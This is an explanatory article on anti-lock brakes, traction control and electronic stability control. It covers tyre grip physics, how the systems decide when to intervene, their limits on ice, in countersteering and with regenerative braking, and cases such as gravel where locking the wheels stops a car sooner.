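# Stability and traction control in cars: surprise, over-reliance and recovery from a skid

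## Grip, skids and the systems that manage them

Anti-lock brakes, traction control and electronic stability control (ESC) are computer systems that automatically act on a car's brakes and engine when a tyre nears the limit of its grip, often before the driver has felt anything wrong. They prevent many crashes. NHTSA, the US government's road safety agency, credits ESC with a 55 percent cut in fatal single-vehicle crashes of passenger cars. But these systems do not prevent every skid, and the question is whether preventing most of them leaves drivers worse off in the rest.

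Such skids will always exist, because no system of this kind can add grip. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the rule that made ESC compulsory in the United States, concedes that a car travelling too fast for the available grip will still drift off the road, though it should not spin. Ice, standing water or a violent swerve can also cause a loss of control, in which the car no longer follows the steering. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) argues that ESC is well suited to preventing a loss of control but poorly suited to acting after one. It treats recovery, the return of such a car to stable travel along its path, as a different problem. In cars on the road today, the driver has to handle recovery.

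### How a tyre grips

A tyre pushes a car sideways when it points at a slight angle, called the slip angle, to its direction of travel. At small slip angles the side force grows in proportion to the angle, so turning the steering wheel twice as far turns the car about twice as hard. At larger angles the force levels off, peaks and then declines, because the patch of rubber touching the road has begun to slide. *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (2023) explains that force along the wheel's own direction follows the same curve. In that direction, slip is the mismatch between how fast the wheel turns and how fast the car travels, and a locked wheel is the extreme case. The peak force, the largest the tyre can exert, is the load on the tyre, F<sub>z</sub>, multiplied by the friction coefficient, μ, which is high on dry asphalt and low on ice.

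Past the point of peak grip, turning the front wheels further into the bend makes the car turn less. Few drivers have any practice at this. According to NHTSA, all of the average driver's experience is in the range where the car responds in proportion to the steering. On dry pavement, that range ends at a sideways acceleration of about half that of gravity (0.5 g). Above it, the car responds differently to the same movement of the steering wheel, and sometimes later.

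A tyre also has to divide its grip between turning and changing speed. On a diagram with braking and driving force along one axis and side force along the other, the total force can point in any direction but cannot reach outside a circle of radius μF<sub>z</sub>. Engineers call this the friction circle. *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) gives the side force still available at a tyre that is already braking or driving with a force F<sub>x</sub>:

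available side force = √((μF<sub>z</sub>)² − F<sub>x</sub>²)

A tyre that carries 4,000 newtons, roughly a quarter of the weight of a 1.6-tonne car, can exert at most 3,600 newtons of grip on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.9. If the driver brakes with half of that, about 3,120 newtons, or 87 percent, remain for turning. If the driver brakes with 90 percent, only 44 percent remains. Braking with all of it leaves nothing, and the tyre cannot turn the car. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same tyre can exert only 400 newtons. Light braking of 360 newtons would barely reduce the force available for turning on the dry road, but on the ice it removes more than half.

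The circle is a simplification of a real tyre's limit, which is closer to an ellipse, according to *AMZ Driverless* (2019), an account of a self-driving racing car. The limit also shrinks once the tyre starts to slide. *Can Physics Teaching be improved by Explanation of Tricks with a Motorcycle?* (2010) puts the loss of deceleration at 15 percent when the wheels lock and slide.

### Understeer, oversteer, sideslip and countersteer

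Understeer means the front tyres are sliding, so the car turns less sharply than the driver is steering. For example, a driver takes a wet motorway exit too fast and turns the wheel, but the car runs wide towards the outer barrier. Most people respond by turning the wheel further, which takes the front tyres further past the point of maximum grip.

In oversteer, the rear tyres slide and the car turns more sharply than the driver is steering. It can happen when a rear-wheel-drive car pulls out of a wet side street with too much accelerator. The driving force uses up the rear tyres' grip, leaving little side force to hold the back of the car in line, so the tail swings out.

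The sideslip angle is the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it is travelling. A car sliding down a snowy street with its nose turned 20 degrees to one side has a sideslip angle of 20 degrees. Yaw rate is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. In NHTSA's example, a car that takes ten seconds to drive halfway round a circle has a yaw rate of 18 degrees per second. That car need not be skidding, while the car on the snowy street may have stopped rotating and still have a large sideslip angle.

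Countersteering means turning the front wheels towards the side to which the rear is sliding. If the tail slides out to the right on a left-hand bend covered in packed snow, the driver turns the wheel to the right, away from the bend. Ilie and colleagues explain that this reduces the slip angle of the front tyres, so they push the nose into the bend less strongly and the rotation slows. Countersteering also means steering away from where the driver wants to go, and NHTSA judged that an average driver in a panic would be unlikely to do it.

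### What the three systems do

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes too hard. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes what happens without them. If the front wheels lock, the car carries straight on and the driver cannot steer it, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. ABS detects a wheel that is about to lock, releases the brake on that wheel until it rolls again, and reapplies the pressure. The German parts maker Bosch gives a rate of up to 40 times a second in *From windshield wiper to e-bike ABS*. The driver needs to keep pressing the pedal firmly. Because the wheel keeps rolling, the tyre stays near its peak grip and keeps some side force for steering.

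Traction control limits wheelspin when the driver accelerates too hard for the available grip. When a driven wheel spins, the system cuts engine torque, brakes the wheel, or does both until the tyre grips again, even if the driver keeps pressing the accelerator. Braking a single spinning wheel also sends torque to the wheel on the other side of the car, which helps when one wheel is on ice and the other is on tarmac.

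ESC corrects the car's direction. It uses the steering angle and speed to calculate how fast the car should be rotating (the reference yaw rate), and compares that with the rotation it measures. NHTSA gives the example of a car in a left-hand bend. If the tail slides out, the car is rotating too fast, and ESC brakes the right front wheel to bring the nose back towards the right. If the front slides wide, the car is rotating too slowly, and ESC brakes the left rear wheel to pull the nose into the bend. In both cases it also cuts engine power. Braking a front wheel leaves its tyre with less side force to turn the nose into the bend, as the friction circle describes, which slows the rotation further. NHTSA therefore argued that ESC can correct a car near the limit of grip more powerfully than an expert can by steering, since extra steering has little effect there. The driver of a car with ESC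 can simply steer where they want to go.

ESC does all this largely with equipment already fitted for the two older systems. ABS supplies the wheel-speed sensors and the valves that control brake pressure at each wheel. Traction control adds the ability to brake a wheel when the driver is not pressing the pedal and to reduce engine power. *Major Safety System Anniversary*, a history by Continental, another large parts maker, records that the company built traction control into its anti-lock unit soon after the unit's launch. ESC adds sensors for steering angle, yaw rate and sideways acceleration, and the software to use them. Because so much of the equipment is shared, ESC adds little to the price of a car with ABS. NHTSA estimated in 2007 that ABS cost $368 per vehicle and ESC only $111 more. Global NCAP, which campaigns for safer cars worldwide, has put the extra cost at about $50.

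### From luxury option to legal requirement

All three systems started on expensive cars. ABS went on sale in December 1978 as an option on the Mercedes-Benz S-Class, according to *Bosch ABS Computer*, from the enthusiasts' site Generation High Output. Bosch dates its traction control to 1986. ESC followed in 1995, again on the S-Class, and was standard only with the 12-cylinder engine. It reached smaller cars after a newly launched Mercedes A-Class rolled over in 1997 during a swerving test for a Swedish car magazine, according to Bosch's *Staying on track*. Mercedes responded by making ESC a standard feature, and other carmakers soon did the same. Both systems reached American buyers later, ABS in 1985 and ESC in 1999, according to The Auto Channel's *Bosch Salutes Heritage and Innovation of Automotive Industry* (2008).

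Carmakers made ABS universal in Europe through a voluntary commitment. UNECE's *Protection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2002) reprints the conclusions of a November 2001 meeting of EU ministers, which record the commitment to fit ABS to all new vehicles from 2003. The date later became 1 July 2004, as Tyrepress' *EC presents eSafety road map* reported. Autocar's *Anti-lock becomes law* wrongly described the change as Brussels legislation, but it does show that buyers would now get ABS on even the cheapest city car. Until then, Renault had charged £565 for it on the Kangoo.

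The United States phased in a requirement for ESC from September 2008, and it covered almost all new light vehicles from September 2011. Every ESC system includes ABS, as Kahane and Dang noted, so the rule also put ABS on every new American car. It did not list traction control separately, but it required ESC to be able to change engine torque. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 661/2009* (2009) required ESC on new types of car from November 2011 and on all new cars from November 2014. According to Autocar Pro's *ESC mandate in all new cars in G20 countries* (2020), seven G20 members, including China, India and Brazil, did not yet require ESC in January 2020.

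### Lost options, surprise and dependence

People arguing about whether these systems harm the driver often mix up three claims: that the system removes useful options, that it surprises the driver, and that the driver comes to depend on it. Each could be true without the others. If the system cuts engine power while an expert is controlling a slide, the expert has lost an option but may have expected it. A driver who goes faster on snow because the car has ESC is depending on the system, though it may never have surprised them.

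Track tests can largely settle whether these systems take options away from the driver, because that claim is about the car. Ilie and colleagues describe how a driver holds a car in a slide by using the accelerator and countersteering together, and a system that cuts engine power takes away the driver's control of the accelerator. NHTSA accepted that drivers may have good reason to switch ESC off when they are stuck in sand or gravel, using snow chains or driving on a race track. A useful test would compare the same skilled driver in the same car and manoeuvre, with the system on and then off. It should count gains as well as losses, because ESC can brake one wheel, which a driver with a single brake pedal cannot do. Even a clear loss for experts might matter little to everybody else, because drivers who would never have countersteered lose nothing when a system makes it unnecessary.

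Surprise lasts a few seconds, when the brake pedal pulses or the engine stops responding as the car crosses a junction and the driver cannot immediately tell why. To study it, researchers need to record how drivers steer and use the pedals just before and after an intervention they did not expect, and compare this with the same event without the intervention. The experiment also has to include cases in which the system fails to hold the car. NHTSA wrote that ESC acts so quickly that the driver does not perceive a need to correct the steering. If that is right, successful interventions may surprise hardly anyone, and the shock may come when the tyres have too little grip for the system to control the car.

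Dependence builds up over months or years. Drivers might take more risks, or they might lose the skill of catching a skid or never learn it. Researchers can look for risk-taking by measuring speed and following distance. In one such study, NHTSA observed cars on the road and found no significant difference in speed between those with ABS and those with conventional brakes, although the ABS cars were slightly faster at each site. That is some evidence against risk-taking, at least with ABS, but it doesn't measure skill, because a driver who keeps to a sensible speed may still not know what to do when the tail slides out. To test skill, researchers would have to compare how people who learned with ESC and people who learned without it handle the same unassisted skid. That gets harder every year, as fewer new drivers learn in cars without ESC.

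Crash records cover far more driving than any experiment, but they are poor at separating the three claims. Kahane and Dang found a rise in fatal run-off-road crashes among cars with ABS and could not explain it. The records are also easy to misread because ESC changes which skids occur. Suppose that without ESC there are 100 skids and 20 of them end in a crash. ESC then prevents 80 of the skids, mostly mild ones, and 10 of the remaining 20 end in a crash. The share of skids that end in a crash rises from 20 percent to 50 percent even though the number of crashes halves, and those 10 drivers might have crashed without ESC too. To find out whether assisted drivers do worse, researchers have to compare them with unassisted drivers in the same skid.

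## How stability and traction control decide to intervene

ESC's computer compares the car's intended and measured rotation many times a second, so each new measurement shows the effect of the last correction. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2006), the proposal that preceded the American rule, included this kind of closed loop in its definition of ESC. The definition also required a way to estimate the sideslip angle, because a car can rotate at the rate the driver asked for and still be sliding sideways.

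### Estimating the driver's intention

Mackenzie (2015), in *Crash avoidance by Electronic Stability Control on Australian high speed rural roads*, describes the control loop using papers by the Bosch engineers who developed it. The computer reads the wheel-speed, steering and motion sensors and the positions of the brake and throttle. It can act on the brakes, engine and gearbox. According to van Zanten, Erhardt and Pfaff in *VDC, The Vehicle Dynamics Control System of Bosch*, Bosch's original system determined the desired motion from the steering angle, the accelerator and the brake pressure. It determined the actual motion from the yaw rate and the sideways acceleration.

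The steering angle and the speed together give the reference yaw rate, r:

r = vδ / (L(1 + v²/v<sub>ch</sub>²))

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles in metres. The result is in radians per second. The characteristic speed, v<sub>ch</sub>, is a constant that describes how strongly a particular model of car understeers. At walking pace the bracket is close to 1, and the car goes almost exactly where its front wheels point. At the characteristic speed the bracket equals 2, so the driver has to turn the front wheels twice as far as at walking pace to follow the same bend. Engineers store L and v<sub>ch</sub> in the computer's memory, and sensors supply v and δ.

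The formula assumes that a tyre's side force keeps growing in proportion to its slip angle, so on a slippery road it can give a yaw rate that the tyres cannot sustain. A car on a steady curve accelerates sideways at v times r, and the tyres can supply at most μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the reference yaw rate needs a cap of about μg/v. The controller in *A Fuzzy Control Algorithm for the Electronic Stability Program* (2011) calculates several candidate values, including such a maximum, and uses the lowest.

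### A bend taken too fast on snow

Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a characteristic speed of 25 metres per second. It enters a bend at exactly that speed, 90 km/h, and the driver turns the front wheels by 2 degrees, or 0.0349 radians. The formula gives:

r = 25 × 0.0349 / (2.7 × 2) = 0.162 radians per second, or about 9.3 degrees per second

Dividing the speed by the yaw rate gives the radius of the curve the driver is asking for, about 155 metres. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the cap is about 20 degrees per second, and the car can easily do as the driver asks. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the cap is:

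0.3 × 9.81 / 25 = 0.118 radians per second, or about 6.7 degrees per second

The tightest curve the car can follow at this speed then has a radius of about 212 metres. Two seconds into the bend, the car is about 2 metres wide of the driver's line, more than half the width of a typical lane.

The car can hold a radius of 155 metres on this snow only below √(μg × 155), which is about 21 metres per second or 77 km/h. ESC can help the car slow to that speed by cutting engine torque and braking, but braking uses grip that the tyres also need for turning. Even if the car braked in a straight line using all its grip, it would need about 29 metres to slow from 90 to 77 km/h. ESC can also help keep the car pointing along its path, but it cannot make the car hold the turn at its entry speed.

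If the computer ignored the cap and rotated the car at the 9.3 degrees per second the driver asked for, the path would still curve at only 6.7 degrees per second, so the sideslip angle would grow by about 2.5 degrees every second. Braking the inner rear wheel could raise the yaw rate this way for a while. *Safety and Performance Enhancement*, a paper from Bosch by Liebemann, Meder and colleagues, explains that this is dangerous because turning the steering wheel has less effect on the car's rotation as the sideslip angle increases. The effect vanishes at about 12 degrees on dry asphalt and about 2 degrees on polished ice. Drivers rarely exceed 2 degrees in everyday traffic, but a sideslip angle that is ordinary on asphalt can leave them unable to steer on ice.

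### When the computer acts

Production cars have no sensor for sideslip angle, so the computer has to estimate it. Mackenzie gives the rate at which it changes in a steady curve:

rate of change of sideslip = a<sub>y</sub>/v − r<sub>m</sub>

In this equation, a<sub>y</sub> is the sideways acceleration and r<sub>m</sub> is the measured yaw rate. The first term is how fast the car's path is curving, and the second is how fast its body is rotating. When the two are equal, the car is moving in the direction it points. A difference between them means the car is starting to slide, and adding up that difference over time gives an estimate of the angle. The computer intervenes when the estimated angle has passed the permitted value and is still growing, even if the yaw rate matches the steering.

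Small differences between the car's measured and calculated rotation are normal, and the system has to ignore them. Suppose worn tyres or a heavy load have lowered the characteristic speed of the car in the example from 25 to 20 metres per second. With the front wheels at 2 degrees on a dry road, it would then rotate at 7.2 degrees per second, but the computer would still calculate 9.3. The car would appear to be understeering although nothing was wrong. One remedy is to update the model as the tyres change. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) tried this in simulation, using the swerve from the American legal test. With an adaptive tyre model, the ESC followed its reference yaw rate more closely than with a fixed model, and the car had a smaller sideslip angle.

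The other remedy is a threshold. *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) gives the complete rules for a full-size driverless race car. The software filters noise out of the yaw rate and sideslip errors, then compares both with thresholds that are higher at low speed, because tight corners produce large values there without a skid. The car's speed and sideslip angle must also exceed set limits before the system acts. The team set all these numbers by hand, using simulations and track tests, and had to balance stability against the lap time lost to needless braking. Makers of road cars face a similar choice and, according to Mackenzie, adjust the permitted sideslip for each model, which makes the interventions sharper or more subtle.

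The timing of interventions has also changed. Bosch's product page *Vehicle dynamics control* describes current software that predicts the car's behaviour and intervenes before the error has built up. An earlier intervention can be gentler, but the driver has less reason to expect it.

### Choosing a wheel and releasing it

In oversteer, ESC brakes the front wheel on the outside of the bend, and in understeer it brakes the rear wheel on the inside. Braking the inner front wheel in understeer would also pull the nose into the bend, but the front tyres are already close to sliding, as Mackenzie explains, and braking one of them would make that worse. For the same reason, ESC does not brake the outer rear wheel in oversteer, although that would also turn the car in the right direction.

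Braking a wheel changes the car's rotation by reducing the tyre's side force and by adding a braking force to one side of the car's centre of mass. Suppose the right front tyre in a left-hand bend has 3,600 newtons of grip, all used for turning, and sits 1.3 metres ahead of the centre of mass and 0.75 metres to the right of it. Its side force turns the nose into the bend with a moment of 3,600 × 1.3, or 4,680 newton-metres. If ESC brakes the wheel with half of the tyre's grip, the side force falls to about 3,120 newtons, and the braking force of 1,800 newtons pulls the nose out of the bend. The tyre's net moment into the bend drops to about 2,700 newton-metres. If braking uses 90 percent of the grip, the moment reverses, and the tyre turns the nose out of the bend with about 390 newton-metres. Liebemann and colleagues describe this as turning the direction of the tyre's force, which works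 even at sideslip angles where steering has little effect.

ESC is better at correcting oversteer than understeer, especially when the driver is braking hard. Braking shifts weight from the rear wheels to the front. ESC corrects oversteer by braking the outer front wheel, which gains grip from this shift, and understeer by braking the inner rear wheel, which loses grip. A driver who brakes in panic as the car runs wide therefore weakens the correction.

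The computer calculates the turning moment needed to correct the car's motion and converts it into brake pressure. Pitschi and colleagues use one controller for the yaw rate error and another for the sideslip error, and add their results. Each responds to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Sometimes no single turning moment can reduce both errors. In that case, *Fuzzy Control Algorithm* gives stability priority over path, on the grounds that a car that has lost stability cannot keep to its path anyway.

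In a petrol car, braking against the engine takes effect sooner than cutting its torque by reducing the air supply, so the race car's software does not adjust the throttle. Even the brakes on that car take about 150 milliseconds to respond, in which time a car at 90 km/h travels almost 4 metres. Cutting torque still matters on a road car because it restores the driven tyres' side force and stops the engine from working against the brakes. In a four-wheel-drive car, the computer may also have to separate the front and rear axles so that braking one wheel does not send torque to another. Liebemann and colleagues say this must happen in under 100 milliseconds.

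ESC stops intervening as the errors shrink, often after more than one correction. In one of Pitschi and colleagues' track tests, the car accelerated too hard out of a left-hand turn and began to spin. ESC braked the outer front wheel until the sideslip angle fell, then the inner front wheel, then the outer one again, as the yaw rate settled at its reference value. The software was correcting the effects of its own braking as well as the original skid.

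### Slip control in ABS and traction control

ABS and traction control work with one wheel or axle at a time and do not need to know where the driver wants to go. They control wheel slip:

wheel slip = (v − ωR) / v

Here ω is the wheel's rotation speed in radians per second and R is the wheel's radius, so ωR is the speed of the tyre's tread around the axle. Slip is 0 percent for a freely rolling wheel and 100 percent for a locked one. If the car travels at 25 metres per second and the tread moves at 22.5, the slip is 10 percent. Under acceleration the tread moves faster than the car, so slip is negative.

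Braking force peaks at a slip of about 10 percent according to Liebemann and colleagues, and about 20 percent in the textbook curve that Mackenzie reproduces. The exact point depends on the tyre and the road. Beyond it, the wheel is unstable. *Vehicle Dynamics Control for Simultaneous Optimization of Tire Emissions and Performance* (2025) explains why with the equation for a driven wheel:

dω/dt = (T − FR) / J

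If the torque on a wheel exceeds the most that the tyre can pass to the road, the wheel speeds up. Past that peak, more slip means less force between tyre and road, so the surplus torque grows and the wheel speeds up faster still. On a wheel with a radius of 0.3 metres and a moment of inertia of 1 kg m², a surplus of 100 newton-metres adds 30 metres per second to the speed of the tread in one second. A braked wheel past its peak slows down and locks, even if the driver presses no harder. No driver could correct this quickly enough with the pedal, particularly when it affects only one of the four wheels.

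The race car's slip controller works in the usual way. When slip passes a threshold, the software stores the current brake pressure and holds it. It then keeps holding, reduces or increases the pressure depending on how large the slip is and whether it is growing or shrinking. Because the brakes respond with a delay, the software uses the direction of change to start releasing a wheel before its slip becomes dangerous. The thresholds also depend on the tyre's slip angle, because a cornering tyre has less grip left for braking. For traction control, the software uses the same logic to brake the rear wheels against the engine.

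ESC sets how much slip each wheel should have and relies on this slip controller to produce it. A fault in the slip calculation therefore affects all three systems.

### Where the estimates fail

The cap on the reference yaw rate depends on the friction coefficient, which is the least reliable input because no sensor measures it directly. According to Mackenzie, ESC can estimate it by braking one wheel too lightly for the driver to notice and comparing the tyre's response with stored slip curves for different surfaces. That result applies to the road under that wheel, and the next stretch may be ice. Friction estimates are most reliable once the tyres are sliding, because the car's acceleration then shows how much grip there is. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses this approach for self-driving race cars. Its software compares the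 motion expected from the controls with the measured motion, and estimates friction only after it has detected slip.

Estimating friction too high or too low does harm. In the example on snow, a computer that used a friction coefficient of 0.5 would calculate a cap of 11 degrees per second. That is above the 9.3 the driver asked for, so the cap would have no effect, and only the limit on sideslip could stop the car from turning too far into the bend. A computer that used 0.2 would hold the car to 4.5 degrees per second. The car would follow a radius of more than 300 metres when the tyres could have managed 212, and it would leave the road sooner than it had to.

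Banked roads distort the sideslip estimate. Ding and Massel (2005), in *Estimation of Vehicle Roll Angle*, point out that a sideways accelerometer also registers part of gravity when the car leans. A bank of 3 degrees changes the reading by about 0.5 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second, the equation for sideslip turns that into an apparent slide that grows by 1.2 degrees every second, even though the tyres are gripping. This can trigger ESC unnecessarily. The computer could correct the reading if it had the bank angle, but calculating the bank angle requires the sideslip angle, and calculating either requires information about tyre grip. Ding and Massel used the signal from the roll-rate sensor already in a car's rollover detection system, and gave the controller a margin of error with each estimate. The errors stayed within that margin in their tests on asphalt and ice, but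 they were larger on ice, where ESC most needs an accurate figure.

ESC can do little when all four tyres are sliding. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres of a 1.6-tonne car can together exert only about 4,700 newtons, whichever wheel the computer brakes. ESC can still rotate the car by changing the direction of those forces, but it cannot tighten the car's path. Gan, Song and colleagues (2026) analysed stability with a simplified car model in *Dual-Envelope Constrained Nonlinear MPC for Distributed Drive Electric Vehicles Drifting*. When only the rear tyres are past their peak grip, the car can balance in a slide, but a small disturbance can upset that balance. When the front tyres are past their peak too, they found that the car diverges from its balance in every direction. Controllers for that region are experimental.

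Sliding on all four wheels can also make the speed measurement wrong, because a production car calculates its speed from how fast its wheels turn. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, but every wheel is turning as if it were travelling at 20. The true slip is 20 percent, but a computer that relied on the wheels alone would calculate a speed of 20 metres per second and no slip. Comparing the wheels with each other reveals a single slipping wheel, but not four wheels slipping equally.

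Aquaplaning is an extreme case of lost grip. A tyre that cannot push water aside fast enough rides up on it, and its friction coefficient falls close to zero. With a coefficient of 0.05, the yaw-rate cap in the example would be about 1 degree per second. The car would carry straight on however the driver steered, and braking a floating wheel would produce almost no force. If only one side runs through the water, the drag on that side can turn the car without any steering. Mackenzie notes that ESC's success in such cases depends on how much the two sides differ.

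Aquaplaning can be worse when it ends than when it begins, because a driver who gets no response from the steering may keep turning the wheel. If the front wheels are at 6 degrees when the tyres touch the road again, the formula gives a reference yaw rate of 28 degrees per second, but wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.6 permits only 13.5 degrees per second. ESC can keep the car within that limit, but the driver still experiences a violent, unintended swerve.

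### Countersteering and the driver's intention

The reference yaw rate is based on the assumption that the driver wants to go where the front wheels point. This is a good assumption in ordinary driving, and for an untrained driver who steers along the road during a skid, but it fails when the driver countersteers. Suppose a car on the same snow is in a left-hand bend at 90 km/h, its tail has slid out to the right, and it is rotating to the left at 15 degrees per second. The driver turns the front wheels 3 degrees to the right to stop the rotation. The formula gives a reference yaw rate of 14 degrees per second to the right, which the friction cap reduces to 6.7. The computer's reference is now a turn to the right, although the driver still wants to follow the bend to the left.

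At first the mistake is harmless. The car is rotating left much faster than the reference value allows, so ESC brakes the right front wheel harder, which helps the driver stop the rotation. But if the driver is still steering right when the rear tyres grip again, the front tyres push the nose to the right. The reference value is still 6.7 degrees per second to the right, so ESC doesn't resist until the car rotates faster than that or the sideslip angle becomes too large. It may even treat the car as understeering and brake the right rear wheel to help it turn. The car swings to the right, its tail goes out to the left, and the driver must catch a second skid, often faster than the first.

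Drivers tend to hold countersteering too long, and Markkula, Benderius and Wahde (2014), in *Comparing and validating models of driver steering behaviour in collision avoidance*, offer an explanation. They fitted several mathematical models to the steering of truck drivers in a simulator, who had to avoid a collision on a slippery road and then stabilise the truck. A very simple rule described much of the steering in the stabilising phase: the driver turns the steering wheel against the rotation at a speed proportional to the yaw rate. A driver who follows this rule keeps adding countersteering while the vehicle rotates, so the steering wheel is furthest over when the rotation stops and starts to come back only once the vehicle has begun to rotate the other way. The race car's automatic countersteering instead depends on how much more the rear tyres are slipping than the front ones, so it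 shrinks to nothing as the rear recovers.

The rule describes the drivers' steering fairly well but not completely. In *Driver behavior models for evaluating automotive active safety*, Markkula (2015) reports that it accounted for 54 percent of the variation in how fast the 24 drivers turned the wheel, and that two novices may have steered differently. The data come from heavy trucks, and Markkula and colleagues only suggest that the result carries over to cars. Still, the result conflicts with ESC's basic assumption. A driver who is quickly turning the wheel to the right wants the vehicle to rotate right, even if the wheel is still left of centre and the computer calculates a left turn.

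Markkula measured the consequences by replaying the recorded manoeuvres in a computer simulation, with and without ESC, using a model of each driver to steer. Where the truck skidded severely without ESC, the system reduced the skid in 96 percent of cases, and the largest sideslip angle fell by 73 percent on average. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the simulated trucks without ESC skidded about twice as far as the real drivers had. In about 3 percent of the replayed manoeuvres, a skid that was moderate without ESC became severe with it. In one of these, the driver had swerved left to avoid the vehicle in front, and ESC added to the leftward rotation as if the driver had intended all of it. The truck then swung from side to side until neither the driver nor ESC could control it.

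A system that also took account of how the driver was moving the steering wheel did better in some of these simulations, and dramatically better in a few. *Improving yaw stability control in severe instabilities* (2015) tested this further with seven truck drivers on a slippery test track. They steered against the rotation, as the simulator drivers had, and there were signs that conventional ESC worked less well than it could in severe skids. The modified versions were promising but needed more work. The problem is real but, at least in trucks, small compared with the benefit of ESC. It mainly affects drivers who are already in a deep skid, which ESC is designed to prevent.

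### Electric motors and regenerative braking

Stability and traction control can act faster with electric motors, which change their torque almost at once, than with a petrol engine, which takes time to respond to its throttle. That delay is why the race car's software relies on the brakes. In cars with a motor for each driven wheel, the computer can also give each of those wheels a different torque. *Traction and Stability Control using Fuzzy-based Controller Integration for Electric Vehicles* (2023) describes a controller for two separate rear motors. One part limits wheel slip, which it estimates from the motors' torque, and another follows a reference yaw rate. A third part combines the two and adjusts the power the driver has asked for.

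Gan and colleagues list fast torque response and independent control of the wheels among the main advantages of such cars. Because a motor can drive a wheel as well as brake it, the computer could correct understeer in a left-hand bend by driving the right rear wheel harder and slowing the left one, which would turn the car without slowing it down. On the snowy bend that would be the wrong choice, since the car needs above all to lose speed. A faster motor can keep a wheel closer to its peak grip without going past it, but it does not give the tyre any more grip, so the cap of 6.7 degrees per second remains. The controller in the 2025 paper on tyre emissions, which its designers tested in simulation, keeps slip below 3.4 percent so that the tyres never use more than 85 percent of their maximum friction.

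Regenerative braking creates a new problem on slippery roads because it slows only the wheels the motor drives, which in many cars are on one axle. When the driver lifts off the accelerator or brakes lightly, the motor acts as a generator, slowing the car and charging the battery. *Electric Racing Kart with BLDC Drive, LiFePO4 Battery System, Traction Control* (2026) explains that in electric and hybrid cars the motor usually does all the light braking, and the hydraulic brakes are added when the driver presses harder. A careful driver brakes lightly on ice, so two tyres may have to do all the braking.

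A rough calculation shows that lifting off the accelerator can be enough to make the driven wheels slip on snow. Suppose that lifting off slows a 1.6-tonne car by 2 metres per second squared. This requires 3,200 newtons of braking force, or 1,600 from each of two driven wheels. A tyre carrying a load of 4,000 newtons can easily supply that on dry asphalt, but it can supply only 1,200 newtons on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Both driven wheels would therefore slip and begin to lock, even though the driver had not touched the brake. In a bend, a rear-wheel-drive car would lose most of the side force at its rear tyres and its tail would slide out, while a front-wheel-drive car would run wide at the front. If all four wheels shared the braking equally, each would need to supply only 800 newtons, which is within the limit on snow.

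The slip controller has to prevent this by reducing the motor's braking, and the friction brakes then have to make up the difference if the driver still wants to slow down. *VEHRON* (2026), a simulation framework for battery-electric cars, represents this split with a single number, the fraction of braking energy that goes to the motor. In practice the fraction stays below 1, because the friction brakes do some of the braking at low speed, in emergency stops and wherever the car's software limits the motor. The motor can release a slipping wheel faster than hydraulic valves can. But the driver may feel the car slow down less than usual just after lifting off the accelerator, which is most alarming on a slippery road.

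## What a skilled driver can do that the systems prevent

ABS, traction control and ESC override the driver, which usually helps. But skilled drivers sometimes lock a wheel, spin a wheel or slide the tail on purpose, and the sensors register the same thing whether the skid is deliberate or a mistake.

### Locking the wheels on gravel and snow

A locked tyre loses grip on a hard road, but on loose gravel or deep snow it digs in and pushes up a wedge of material that helps slow the car. To get this effect, the driver only has to brake as hard as possible with the front wheels straight. ABS keeps the tyre rolling, so the wedge doesn't build up.

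Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999), in *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, measured the cost. A professional driver with 17 years of experience braked nine vehicles, from compact cars to SUVs, with ABS working and with it disconnected. On a bed of crushed limestone 5 centimetres deep, all nine stopped sooner from 56 km/h with ABS disconnected. ABS lengthened these stops by 27.2 percent on average, but it shortened stops on nearly every other surface:

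| Surface (straight-line stops) | Change in stopping distance with ABS, lightly loaded | Fully loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Loose gravel | +30.0% | +24.6% |
| Grass | +7.1% | −6.9% |
| Dry concrete | −9.8% | −12.7% |
| Wet asphalt | −11.4% | −17.2% |
| Wet polished concrete | −16.7% | −23.1% |
| Wet sealed asphalt, like a badly worn road | −17.6% | −26.6% |

The difference can be larger on a real gravel road. Macnabb, Ribarits and colleagues (1998), in *ABS Performance on Gravel Roads*, tested six vehicles with ABS on a freshly graded road in British Columbia, and all six slowed less quickly with ABS on. A Chevrolet Cavalier needed 25 metres to stop from 50 km/h with ABS, but 16 metres from 52 km/h without it. The largest reported increase in stopping distance was about 60 percent. With that increase, a car braking from 50 km/h with ABS would still be travelling at about 31 km/h at the point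 where it would have stopped without ABS.

Macnabb and colleagues saw no appreciable rotation when the wheels locked with ABS off, even from 77 km/h. But they tested only straight-line stops, in which the driver did not need to steer around anything.

Silberberg's *Balancing Braking Performance and Lateral Traction on Soft Ground* (2026) reports a similar result from a model of a heavy three-axle vehicle on soils such as clay and sand. Braking force kept rising with wheel slip until the wheel locked, without the early peak found on a paved road. From 30 km/h, the simulated vehicle stopped in about 9 metres at 90 percent slip, compared with about 12 metres at the 20 to 24 percent typical of ABS. However, braking at such high slip causes a loss of steering.

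Locking the wheels can be better than using ABS even when the loose layer is thin. *Experimental investigation of a maneuver selection algorithm for vehicles* (2022) describes software that selects the best emergency manoeuvre for the ground under a vehicle. At about 11 km/h, it generally selected ABS on hard ground but selected locking the front wheels on a 3-centimetre layer of soil.

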